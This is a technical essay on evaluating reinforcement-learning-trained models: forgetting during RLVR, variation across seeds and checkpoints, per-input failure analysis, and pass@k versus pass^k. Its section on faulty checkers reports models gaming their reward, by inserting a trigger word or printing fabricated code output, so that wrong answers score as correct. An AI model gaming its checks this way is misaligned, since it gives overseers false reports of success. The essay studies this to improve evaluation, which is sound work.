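When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that reads text and images, was trained with GRPO on picture-and-text problems, its accuracy on the validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps. But the number of validation problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, to roughly 190 of the 500 or so it had ever solved. Accuracy stayed flat because newly solved problems nearly offset newly lost ones. Some of the rise may be chance, because a problem that the model has a steady 50% chance of solving will eventually be solved in one evaluation and missed in a later one.

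A second test reduces that uncertainty by sampling 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training. GRPO raised the average success rate from 26.9% to 48.6%. Of the 292 problems that the original model had solved at least once but no more than half the time, 119 ended above 80% and 32 fell to zero out of 64. A few of those zeros may be bad luck, since a model with a true success rate of one in 64 on a problem will fail all 64 attempts more than a third of the time.

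The model also slipped on training problems it had previously mastered. In 269 (21%) of 1,275 reviews of these problems, it got at least one of its eight answers wrong, though it did not get all eight wrong in any review. These figures count reviews rather than problems, so the same problem can appear more than once. The model may never have solved some of the missed problems reliably, since a policy with a 90% success rate on a problem gets all eight answers right 43% of the time.

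These reviews come from ReMind, the remedy that Qin and colleagues propose. It works as follows:

1. When the model masters a problem, the problem joins a queue with probability 0.25.
2. Every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace up to a tenth of the training batch, and the model writes new answers to them.
3. If all the new answers are right, the problem leaves the queue. If any is wrong, the problem goes to the back for another review.

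A problem that gets both right and wrong answers has a gradient again, so the review also retrains the model on it. Reviews take up only about 2% of the training problems. The average score over eight benchmarks was 57.88 for the original model, 60.25 after GRPO and 64.06 after GRPO with ReMind. The number of validation problems that went from partly solved to unsolved dropped from 32 to 20.

Three more runs of ReMind scored between 64.16 and 64.21, but the GRPO figure comes from a single run. Much of the gain seems to come from going back to old problems at all, since reviewing randomly chosen problems from earlier in training, with the same budget, gave 62.92. Training for longer was less effective. GRPO ended a second pass through the data with a validation accuracy of 0.497, compared with 0.539 for ReMind after one pass.

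*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints in pairs. For an earlier checkpoint i and a later checkpoint j, the forgetting rate is the share of validation problems that i solves and j doesn't, and the learning rate is the share that j solves and i doesn't. (This learning rate is unrelated to the step size of the same name.) The paper arranges these rates in two matrices, each with a row and a column for every checkpoint.

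For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the forgetting rate was often above 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints, though the model also kept solving new problems. Its reward on the training problems rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on the validation problems stalled much earlier. The validation set was the 30-problem AIME 2024 contest, so each problem moves the rate by more than three percentage points.

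Zeng and colleagues try to reduce forgetting by restarting reinforcement learning every 200 steps. At the end of each round, they collect the model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved. They then go back to the weights from the start of the round, train them on those answers with supervised learning, and begin the next round from the result. Forgetting was about as common as before within a round, but much less common from one round to the next. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training of similar length.

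### Which problems gain from training

If the gradient depends on p(1 − p), problems of middling difficulty should gain the most. Kim and colleagues tested this on the MATH problems with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They sampled 256 answers to each question before and after RLVR and grouped the questions by how many of the original model's answers were right. They report these changes on the training questions:

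| Right answers out of 256 before training | Change in average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 points |
| 1–4 | +0.6 points |
| 17–64 | +24.7 points |
| 65–128 | +36.6 points |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves easier questions at the expense of the hardest. There is good evidence that hard questions gain little, but weaker evidence that they get worse. Of the 18 test questions that started with one to four right answers, three (16.7%) fell to zero. Chance alone could explain this, since a question with a constant success rate of two in 256 would get no right answers in 256 attempts about 13% of the time. The share of test questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%.

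A missing reward gradient can't be the whole explanation either. Kim and colleagues also trained the original model by supervised learning on a stronger model's correct answers, using only questions the original could already solve at least occasionally. The hard questions in that training set came with correct answers to learn from, yet the success rate on seven of the same 18 test questions fell to zero.

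Qin and colleagues found much larger gains on hard problems. With ordinary GRPO, the average success rate rose to 10.1% on 240 validation problems that the original model had never solved in 64 attempts, and from 4.7% to 44.3% on another 137 that it had solved in at most 10% of attempts. Their model was larger, and their training set contained only problems that another model had failed four times out of four. The hard problems may have faced less competition because each batch contained fewer easy ones.

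Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, have since tested this idea in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They divided MATH problems by difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different parts of the set. The table below gives the percentage of problems in three benchmarks that each version solved at least once in 128 attempts.

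| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training only on hard problems avoided most of the losses and gave small gains on two of the three benchmarks. "Hard" here means seldom solved, because the experiment excluded problems that were still unsolved at the end of training.

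As training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved. But it also stopped solving easy ones, and the total fell. An engineer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the model had learned nothing new.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to "primacy bias", an excessive reliance on what the network learned first. To test this, they trained a small image classifier on a set in which some classes were rare, then used reinforcement learning. The rarer a class had been in that set, the longer the network took to learn it. A network that started from random weights didn't lose coverage in the same way. In language models, they found that reinforcement learning barely changes the network's internal features, so performance improves slowly on problems that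 those features handle badly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. During standard training, some problems that the original model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. They also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. This is possible if the algorithm gives wrong answers a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, because the update then makes those answers less likely. On difficult benchmarks, the resulting model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original.

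Standard training puts little effort into unsolved inputs. In Chen and colleagues' main run, the share of groups with seven or eight right answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems that were already solved or nearly solved.

Researchers disagree about how far RLVR can extend what a model solves. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reviews both sides. Sceptics point out that the gap between original and trained models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts. Optimists cite long training runs with periodic resets, which produced solutions that sampling from the original model didn't, and which brought the largest gains where the original was weak. The newer experiments suggest that both are partly right. Training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't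 solve before, but on familiar material it may lose more than it gains.

### When the checker is wrong

All of this assumes that the reward is correct. But the checking program in RLVR can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Earlier studies mostly modelled these errors as random and found that they slow training without changing the result much. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that follow a pattern.

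Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect checker exists. This let them train with a faulty checker while measuring the true success rate. With the perfect checker, success rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their true success rate levelled off below that of models trained with the perfect checker. Another faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write code followed by made-up output, and their true success rate fell to nearly zero, even though these answers earned full reward.

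A third checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned a reward, so the groups provided no gradient and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues then restricted the checker to accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This version made fewer mistakes at the start of training but led to worse results. A checker's average error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will harm training.

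In tests with many different trigger phrases, the outcome depended more on how common the phrase was at the start and whether it tended to appear in right or wrong answers. Training collapsed when a common phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, but rare phrases of this kind usually disappeared.

False negatives did less harm when the model could avoid them by changing its answers. When a checker rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese and another inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later. But a model can't change the problem it receives. If a checker rejects every answer to a certain class of problems, every group of answers to those problems is marked all wrong, and Egashira and colleagues note that the model then gets no useful signal from them.

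False positives on one class of problems are harder to notice. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems and reaches a true success rate of 0.9 on 950 of them. On the other 50, the checker accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and the model learns to write the phrase and gets all 50 wrong. The measured average is 0.905, but the true average is 0.855. This is an extrapolation from the work of Egashira and colleagues, who applied each error to all problems. An error limited to one class would affect the average even less.

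Breaking the results down by input doesn't help if the same checker supplies the marks. The 50 failing problems would each show a success rate of 1.0, higher than the rest. (A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is correct on every training input, a failure that appears only when conditions change.)

Using a perfect checker for one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had levelled off. In the "python" case, preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Where a perfect checker takes too many resources to use in training, a developer can still have it or a human expert check a sample of answers from each class of problem, including the classes with perfect scores.

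## Breaking results down by training seed

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies that fail on different inputs. A developer will deploy only one of these policies, and the average over seeds doesn't describe how that policy performs, so evaluations should report results for each policy separately.

A breakdown by seed takes four steps:

1. Save the finished policy from every seed, including the ones that trained badly.
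2. Run each policy for many episodes on the same list of inputs.
3. Plot one point per seed and look for separate groups.
4. List the inputs on which each policy fails and compare the lists.

Reinforcement learning researchers lack a good justification for leaving out bad runs. Researchers who study rats often exclude animals that perform poorly, and Patterson and colleagues explain that these researchers can justify this because geneticists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge about their bad runs. Every policy also has to be tested on the same inputs. Otherwise, one may look worse only because it was tested on harder ones.

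The lists in the last step help show where a failure comes from. Suppose two policies each fail completely on five of 100 inputs. If the failures were unrelated, the lists would share 0.25 inputs on average (5 × 5 / 100). If they share four, the cause is probably something both runs had in common, such as the reward or the training data.

### Two groups behind one mean

In an early demonstration, *Let's Play Again*, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Smith College trained policies with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each algorithm and game. They then ran each trained policy for 100 games. A2C's mean score on Q*bert was 2,425, which was among the least common scores because most games ended in one of two clusters, one below the mean and one above it.

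Scores can form two clusters for different reasons. On Q*bert, a single A2C policy had both good and bad games, so picking another of the ten seeds would probably not have removed the bad ones. On Space Invaders, PPO's scores formed two clusters when the researchers pooled all ten policies, because some seeds had produced better policies than others. A developer could discard the weaker policies in that case. A histogram of the pooled scores can look much the same in both cases, so the tester has to plot each seed separately to tell them apart.

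The tester also needs many episodes per policy. On Seaquest, all ten policies trained with the ACKTR algorithm had similar ranges of scores. With only a few episodes each, chance would have made some look better than others. Running extra episodes takes far less computing power than training a new policy.

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained each of five methods with 50 seeds and plotted every run. In one task, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that represents a course of medical treatment. The patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, after which they tend to improve for good. The agent can also give a medicine that relieves the symptoms at once but has harmful side effects. The agent can't directly observe whether the lasting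 improvement has begun.

Ordinary Q-learning, one of the methods, has no memory of the sites the agent has visited. Its policies completed the sequence in 42.2% of the final test episodes, but their success rates varied widely. Of the 50 policies, 16 completed it at most 15% of the time and 25 completed it in more than half of their episodes. These counts use each policy's rate smoothed over recent checkpoints. In a plot of the returns, the poor policies form a dense cluster and the better ones are broadly spread. The method that Corazza and colleagues propose infers the hidden sequence during training, and all 50 of its policies ended close together at the top.

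Some of the 16 poor policies may still succeed in up to 15% of episodes. Because every episode begins in the same cell, the experiment can identify bad seeds but not bad starting positions.

With few seeds, a researcher might miss a group of runs that perform poorly. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the DQN algorithm 250 times on each of several small tasks and settings. On Lunar Lander, with one setting of the step size, most runs did well but a long tail did badly. A researcher who had run three seeds would most likely have reported the average of the good runs and concluded that the algorithm was stable.

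### How many seeds a tester needs

If a fraction q of seeds produce policies with a certain fault, the chance that at least one of K randomly chosen seeds produces such a policy is 1 − (1 − q)^K.

| Number of seeds | Fault in 5% of seeds | Fault in 30% of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 59 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a fault affects one seed in 20, a tester needs 59 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a tester trains 20 seeds and all pass, they can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 14% of seeds. With only five seeds, all passing, that limit rises to about 45%. These figures assume that the tests reveal the fault whenever a policy has it.

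Researchers need far fewer seeds to estimate a mean than to find a rare fault. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports results for 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Going from two seeds to five narrowed the confidence interval by about three quarters, and on most tasks further seeds added little. But those further seeds might reveal a rare fault. *CRAX* also warns that a few seeds can agree closely by chance, which makes the result look settled when it isn't.

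It takes more than one bad run to recognise a group of them. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes agents whose results fell into two groups, with a roughly 30% chance that any one run landed in the bad group. With five seeds, a statistical test found no clear evidence of two groups, and the second group became visible only with the tenth seed. This is expected, because the chance of getting at least two bad runs is 47% with five seeds and 85% with ten.

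The same study suggests that testers should vary more than the seed. It used three batches of training data, with eight seeds for each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in results. Most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. Comparing seeds on the old data therefore may not show everything that could change if a developer collects new data before the next training run.

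### Choosing the best of several policies

A developer who has trained 20 policies can sensibly deploy the one with the highest test score, but that score is probably too high. Suppose all 20 policies have a true success rate of 90% and the developer tests each on 50 episodes. On average, the highest score will be 97%, with the extra seven points due to luck.

*Let's Play Again* explains that this bias grows with the number of policies and shrinks with the number of test episodes. The bias is also worse when some policies' scores vary more than others', because the comparison tends to favour the more variable policies, which are more likely to produce an unusually high result. Some researchers choose the policy with the highest single score, which makes this problem worse.

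The simplest remedy is to run the chosen policy again on fresh episodes and report only the new results. In the example, the new score would average about 90%. Developers can also avoid the problem by not using test results to choose a seed or checkpoint. *MLToolBench*, for example, reports test results for the final checkpoint of every seed.

Running new episodes on the same inputs corrects for chance variation between episodes, but not for luck in which inputs were chosen. Suppose the test uses 50 inputs from a very large set, and each of the 20 policies fails completely on a few inputs in that set, different for each policy. The top-scoring policy may be one whose failures all lie outside the test, and it would score just as high if the developer reran the same 50 inputs. The developer also needs to test on new inputs to detect this.

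### Checkpoints from the same run

A single training run also produces many policies, because every update changes the weights. Engineers save some of these as checkpoints and often deploy the last one. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied how much can change from one update to the next.

The researchers trained simulated robots to walk and run with three algorithms, using 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed, which gave 600 policies. They tested 1,000 updates on each policy, applying each update separately to the original policy and running the result for one episode. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the update alone.

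Rahn and colleagues counted an update as a failure if the resulting return fell below half of that policy's most common return. Many policies had failure rates as high as roughly 10%. Policies with the same average return could have very different failure rates. In one such pair, the fragile policy had a curved gait and was sometimes faster than the stable one, which walked upright.

The failures were sudden. A failing policy typically collected reward at the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep. In one task, the robot then fell and the episode ended. In another, it got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, though it sometimes recovered.

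The quality of the last checkpoint may therefore depend on the exact update at which training stopped. Corazza and colleagues found an extreme case in the treatment task. They also trained a version of DQN that sees the last four steps, and tested it every 1,000 training steps. In 39 of its 50 runs, the share of episodes in which it completed the sequence fell at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. Averaging over seeds or checkpoints would hide these falls.

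Each checkpoint that a developer might deploy should therefore have its own row in the success table. A developer who picks the best row again needs fresh episodes and inputs to evaluate that policy. They can repeat the experiment by Rahn and colleagues on it to see how often a small update would break it. Rahn and colleagues suggest that fragile policies may transfer poorly from a simulator to a real robot, although their experiments don't test this.

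They also tried a procedure for making a policy less fragile. Before accepting an update, it samples further updates from the new policy, runs the resulting policies, and averages the worst returns. It rejects the update if this average is too far below the old policy's. Over 40 updates, the procedure reduced the failure rate more than ordinary training did. But each update requires many extra episodes, which are easier to run in a fast simulator than on a physical robot.

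### Seeds in language-model training

The effect of the seed depends partly on which stage of a language model's training it varies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, varied the seed during supervised fine-tuning, the training on supplied answers that often comes before reinforcement learning. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, and the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of weights they added to the model.

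The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. The second run scored lower mostly because of logic, where it got 35.6 compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. It also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%, so part of the problem was the format of its answers. The language and length of the reasoning barely differed between runs.

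Changing the seed had an even larger effect in another comparison, where the model's success rate on logic questions whose correct answer was "true" fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two classes of question didn't change.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew all five conclusions about training data and methods that they had drawn from differences smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. They estimate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 seeds per version, although three runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds.

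In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) varied the seed during reinforcement learning with GRPO. Their model follows a group conversation and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak. To test whether the reasoning affects the decision, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler. For the original model, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, measures how much the content of the remaining half matters.

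They trained three seeds with a reward for correct decisions and three with an added bonus for decisions that depend on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With added bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

A researcher with one run of each could have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18 or lowered it by 0.047, depending on the seeds. Each of the six gaps was statistically significant in a test across conversations, but such a test accounts only for variation from the choice of conversations, not for variation between training runs. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should treat each run, rather than each test item, as one observation.

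Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, also varied the reinforcement learning seed, but their main result held for every seed. Their models write programs for competition problems. One reward required a program to pass every test, while another required it to pass only tests with small inputs, which slow programs can also pass. The researchers trained three seeds with each reward at two model sizes.

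When the larger, 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward based only on small tests, its programs exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across seeds. With all tests, the figure was 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% with small tests to 49.0% with all tests. Overall success rates were 61.7% and 61.6%, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have seen almost no difference between the rewards.

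These two studies of reinforcement learning don't contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues measured an effect several times larger than the variation between seeds. In Mendi and Bent's study, the two rewards differed by 0.056 on average, which is less than the standard deviation across seeds of about 0.09 for the simpler reward. Seeds can also matter very little. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to locate items on a computer screen, reports differences of at most 0.9 percentage points between three GRPO runs started from the same checkpoint.

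Even when totals are stable across seeds, the seeds may fail on different inputs. Zheng and colleagues compared the seeds' failure rates but not which problems each seed failed. In a separate experiment, they blended the weights of two trained models in different proportions. The success rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat over a wide range of blends, but 47.2% of the problems were solvable with some blends and not others. Chance explains some of this, because they sampled only ten answers per problem, but similar differences between seeds would not show up in the totals either.

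### When only one run is affordable

One run of the 32-billion-parameter model without tools used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, so 59 such runs would take more than 660,000 GPU-hours. Mendi and Bent's runs took two to three hours each, so a small project can often repeat its runs when a large one can't.

A developer with a single run can still test the policy they intend to deploy, along with its last few checkpoints, on many inputs with several episodes on each. Enlarging the test is often the easiest improvement. In *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on one or a few processors, the ranking from one evaluation changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500.

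The developer may also be able to repeat part of the training or use a smaller model. They can train several seeds of a smaller model, as Zheng and colleagues did with 7 billion parameters, although smaller models may vary more between seeds. Or they can repeat only the reinforcement learning stage from one fine-tuned checkpoint, as in *MLToolBench* and *WinDOM*, but this leaves out any variation from the earlier stage, which was as large as 7.7 points for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

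A single run can't provide evidence about the training method. The developer doesn't know whether another seed would have solved an input the policy fails on, or whether the next policy trained the same way would pass the same tests. Retraining produces a new policy, even with the same code and data, so the developer needs to repeat all the tests.

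## Breaking results down by input

A developer who has chosen a policy still needs to know which inputs it fails on. To find out, they have to estimate its success rate on each input separately:

1. Fix a list of inputs and define success.
2. Run the policy several times on each input.
3. Rank the inputs by success rate.
4. Run fresh episodes on every input where the policy never succeeded.
5. Group the confirmed failures by the features they share.
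6. Read or watch the failed episodes to find the cause.

Testing a policy on a fixed list of inputs makes later results comparable with earlier ones. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes tests of robot arms that had learned to fold a T-shirt by imitating human operators. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions of the shirt. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight attempts from those positions. Because the starting positions were the same, the researchers could suspect that something else in the surroundings had changed.

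### Complete failure or bad luck

Suppose a policy fails all eight episodes on an input. Its true success rate there could still be well above zero. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with n failures in a row is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy fails all eight episodes on an input, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate for that input is about 31%, because a policy that succeeds 31% of the time fails eight times in a row in about one case out of 20.

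Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. If a policy succeeds half the time on each of 1,000 inputs, it will fail all eight episodes on about four of them, although those four are no harder than the rest. Both problems shrink with more episodes, as the table shows.

| Episodes per input | Highest success rate compatible with no successes | False alarms among 1,000 inputs with success rate 0.5 | False alarms among 1,000 inputs with success rate 0.1 |
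|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 4 | 430 |
| 20 | 14% | under 0.01 | 122 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |

Running 300 episodes on every input would be wasteful, since most inputs produce a success early on. Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.9 on 900 inputs, 0.3 on 90 and zero on ten. Eight episodes on each input take 8,000 episodes and leave about 15 inputs without a success, five of which have a rate of 0.3. Another 50 episodes on each of those 15 add only 750 to the total and will almost certainly produce a success on each of the five. This procedure never clears an input with a success rate of exactly zero, because such an input never produces a success.

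For each of the ten remaining inputs, 50 failures in 50 fresh episodes put the upper bound on the success rate at 5.8%. Only the fresh episodes count, as when choosing the best of several policies. They also need new random draws, because reusing the same random seed may make the second run repeat the first.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a set of tasks. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The measure pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed, again averaged over tasks. If p is the success rate on one task, then

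- pass@k = the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = the mean of p^k.

Researchers first used pass@k for programs written by language models, where tests can identify a working attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where an agent must succeed every time.

The table below shows both measures for the earlier example of two policies, each with a mean success rate of 0.9. The steady agent has this rate on every task, while the patchy agent always fails on one task in ten.

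| | Mean success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Patchy agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both measures distinguish the agents, but pass^8 gives the higher score to the patchy agent, the only one with complete failures. Pass@k is more useful for finding such failures. As k grows, it approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving, so 1 − pass@k approaches the share that it never solves. By contrast, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails.

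The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, says that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task, whose pass^10 is about 6%. But an agent that always solves the same 75% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 75% on both measures for any k.

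Yao and colleagues also give formulas for estimating both measures from n trials per task. If c of the trials succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. With six successes in ten trials and k = 3, this is 20/120, or 0.17. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.22, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.97, because four of the 120 possible groups of three trials contain only failures.

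In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and another language model plays the customer. A program checks the final state of the database and whether the agent's replies contain the required information. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent using gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and much worse on others.

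Later benchmarks adopted the measure. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents on maintaining industrial equipment, uses pass^k because operators can't keep retrying until something works. But by default it reports pass^1, which is the mean success rate and doesn't measure consistency across repeated attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) extends pass^k to long tasks and tracks how it falls as they take longer. It cites τ-bench's 25% result as pass@8, but that label must be wrong because pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1.

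Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that agents often couldn't repeat their own successes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. But their consistency score may overrate weak models, because it counts a model that always fails a task as consistent.

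### Comparing two versions task by task

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On a set of tasks called OSWorld, one agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% only some of the time and about 22% never. Some of the 22% may not be complete failures, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

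To compare two versions of an agent, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a task reliably solved if every attempt at it succeeds. They then count the tasks that only the new version solves reliably (b) and those that only the old version does (c). McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, uses the number

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If 15 tasks improve and five get worse, the test statistic is (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5) = 5, which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect a change from one success in three attempts to two.

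Neither test replaces the list of tasks. If 20 tasks improve and 20 get worse, McNemar's statistic is zero, even though 20 tasks no longer work reliably for users of the old version. The same can happen during RLVR, where a model can stop solving some problems as it learns to solve others.

In one experiment, researchers turned off random word selection in three models. The number of reliably solved tasks rose by 20 for one model and 19 for another but fell by 20 for the third. Without randomness, an agent may consistently repeat its mistakes as well as its successes.

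In another experiment, the researchers rewrote each task to state what the checking program looks for, without giving away the solution. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, and from 61.2% to 67.3% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the earlier failures were therefore due at least partly to unclear instructions.

### Failures caused by the test

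An input can also have no successes because the test is broken. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials on a task, the task is more likely to be at fault than the agent. One task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but its tests checked for the script in one particular place. In another task, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, and the checker marked this as a failure.

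Faulty tasks can make up much of a benchmark. When Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, they ran each shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected every task with a low or zero success rate. Yet a later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24 tasks, and accuracy on the remaining 26 was much higher.

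Ranking inputs by success rate puts broken and impossible ones at the top of the list of failures. Rutherford and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried choosing training levels for a simulated robot by failure rate. The method did well when they restricted it to solvable levels, but did badly without that restriction because it kept choosing levels that no policy could solve.

Before counting an input as a complete failure, a tester should show that a solution exists. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes all the checks. In a game or simulator, a tester can instead show that another policy succeeds on the input.

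### Testing every start and goal on a grid

None of this statistical work is necessary on Dash's eight-by-eight grid, because nothing is random after training. Dash needed only one episode per policy for each of the 4,032 combinations of start and goal. The 20 policies had a mean success rate of 0.44.

Success during training did not predict these results well. In the last 100 training episodes, the best policy and one of the two worst had similar success rates, 53% and 49%. In the full test, they scored 0.67 and 0.26. The random moves during training may explain part of the second policy's drop, because they can free a policy that is stuck in a loop.

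Dash explains the failures by mapping where each policy goes. For a fixed goal, the policy always moves from a given cell to the same next cell, called its successor. The successor map shows the grid with an arrow from each cell to its successor. Because the grid has only 64 cells, any path along the arrows eventually returns to a cell it has already visited, then repeats the same loop forever.

Dash uses "attractor" to mean a place where paths end up. An attractor can be the goal, a cell at the edge where the policy keeps pushing against the wall, or a loop of several cells. All the cells whose paths lead to an attractor form its basin. The policy reaches the goal from every cell in the goal's basin if the path takes at most 16 steps.

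The maps show why the policy mentioned earlier always reaches the goal at (3, 4) but never the one at (7, 3). Paths from every cell lead to (3, 4), but when the goal is (7, 3), on the edge, they end at several other attractors, depending on the starting cell. For the goal at (4, 3), one diagonal step from (3, 4), the success rate is low because paths from most cells end in a loop in the upper part of the grid.

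Local goal support is quick to check and predicts most of these failures. It is the share of a goal's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps into the goal. A goal has four neighbours in the interior of the grid, three on an edge and two in a corner.

If local goal support is zero, the policy can't reach the goal from any other cell, however many steps it gets. The policy moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter the goal from a neighbouring cell, and zero support means that it doesn't step into the goal from any neighbour.

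The converse also holds. If support is above zero, at least one neighbour leads into the goal, and an episode that starts at that neighbour succeeds in one step. When the input is the goal, the complete failures are therefore exactly the goals with zero support. Dash's figures imply that 114 of the 1,280 pairs of seed and goal, or about 9%, have zero support.

Dash defines failure more broadly, as any goal that the policy reaches from fewer than a quarter of the starts. By this definition, 666 of the 1,280 pairs are failures. The table shows how well different limits on local support identify them. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that the rule flags. The counts follow from the rates Dash reports.

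| Flag a goal if its support is | Pairs flagged | Failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 114 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 or less | 672 | 619 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| 0.75 or less | 827 | 662 | 0.800 | 0.994 |

The 0.5 rule did almost as well on a 12-by-12 grid, with a precision of 0.939 and a recall of 0.903. For one policy on the 8-by-8 grid, the rule takes only 224 single-step checks, compared with 4,032 episodes of up to 16 steps each.

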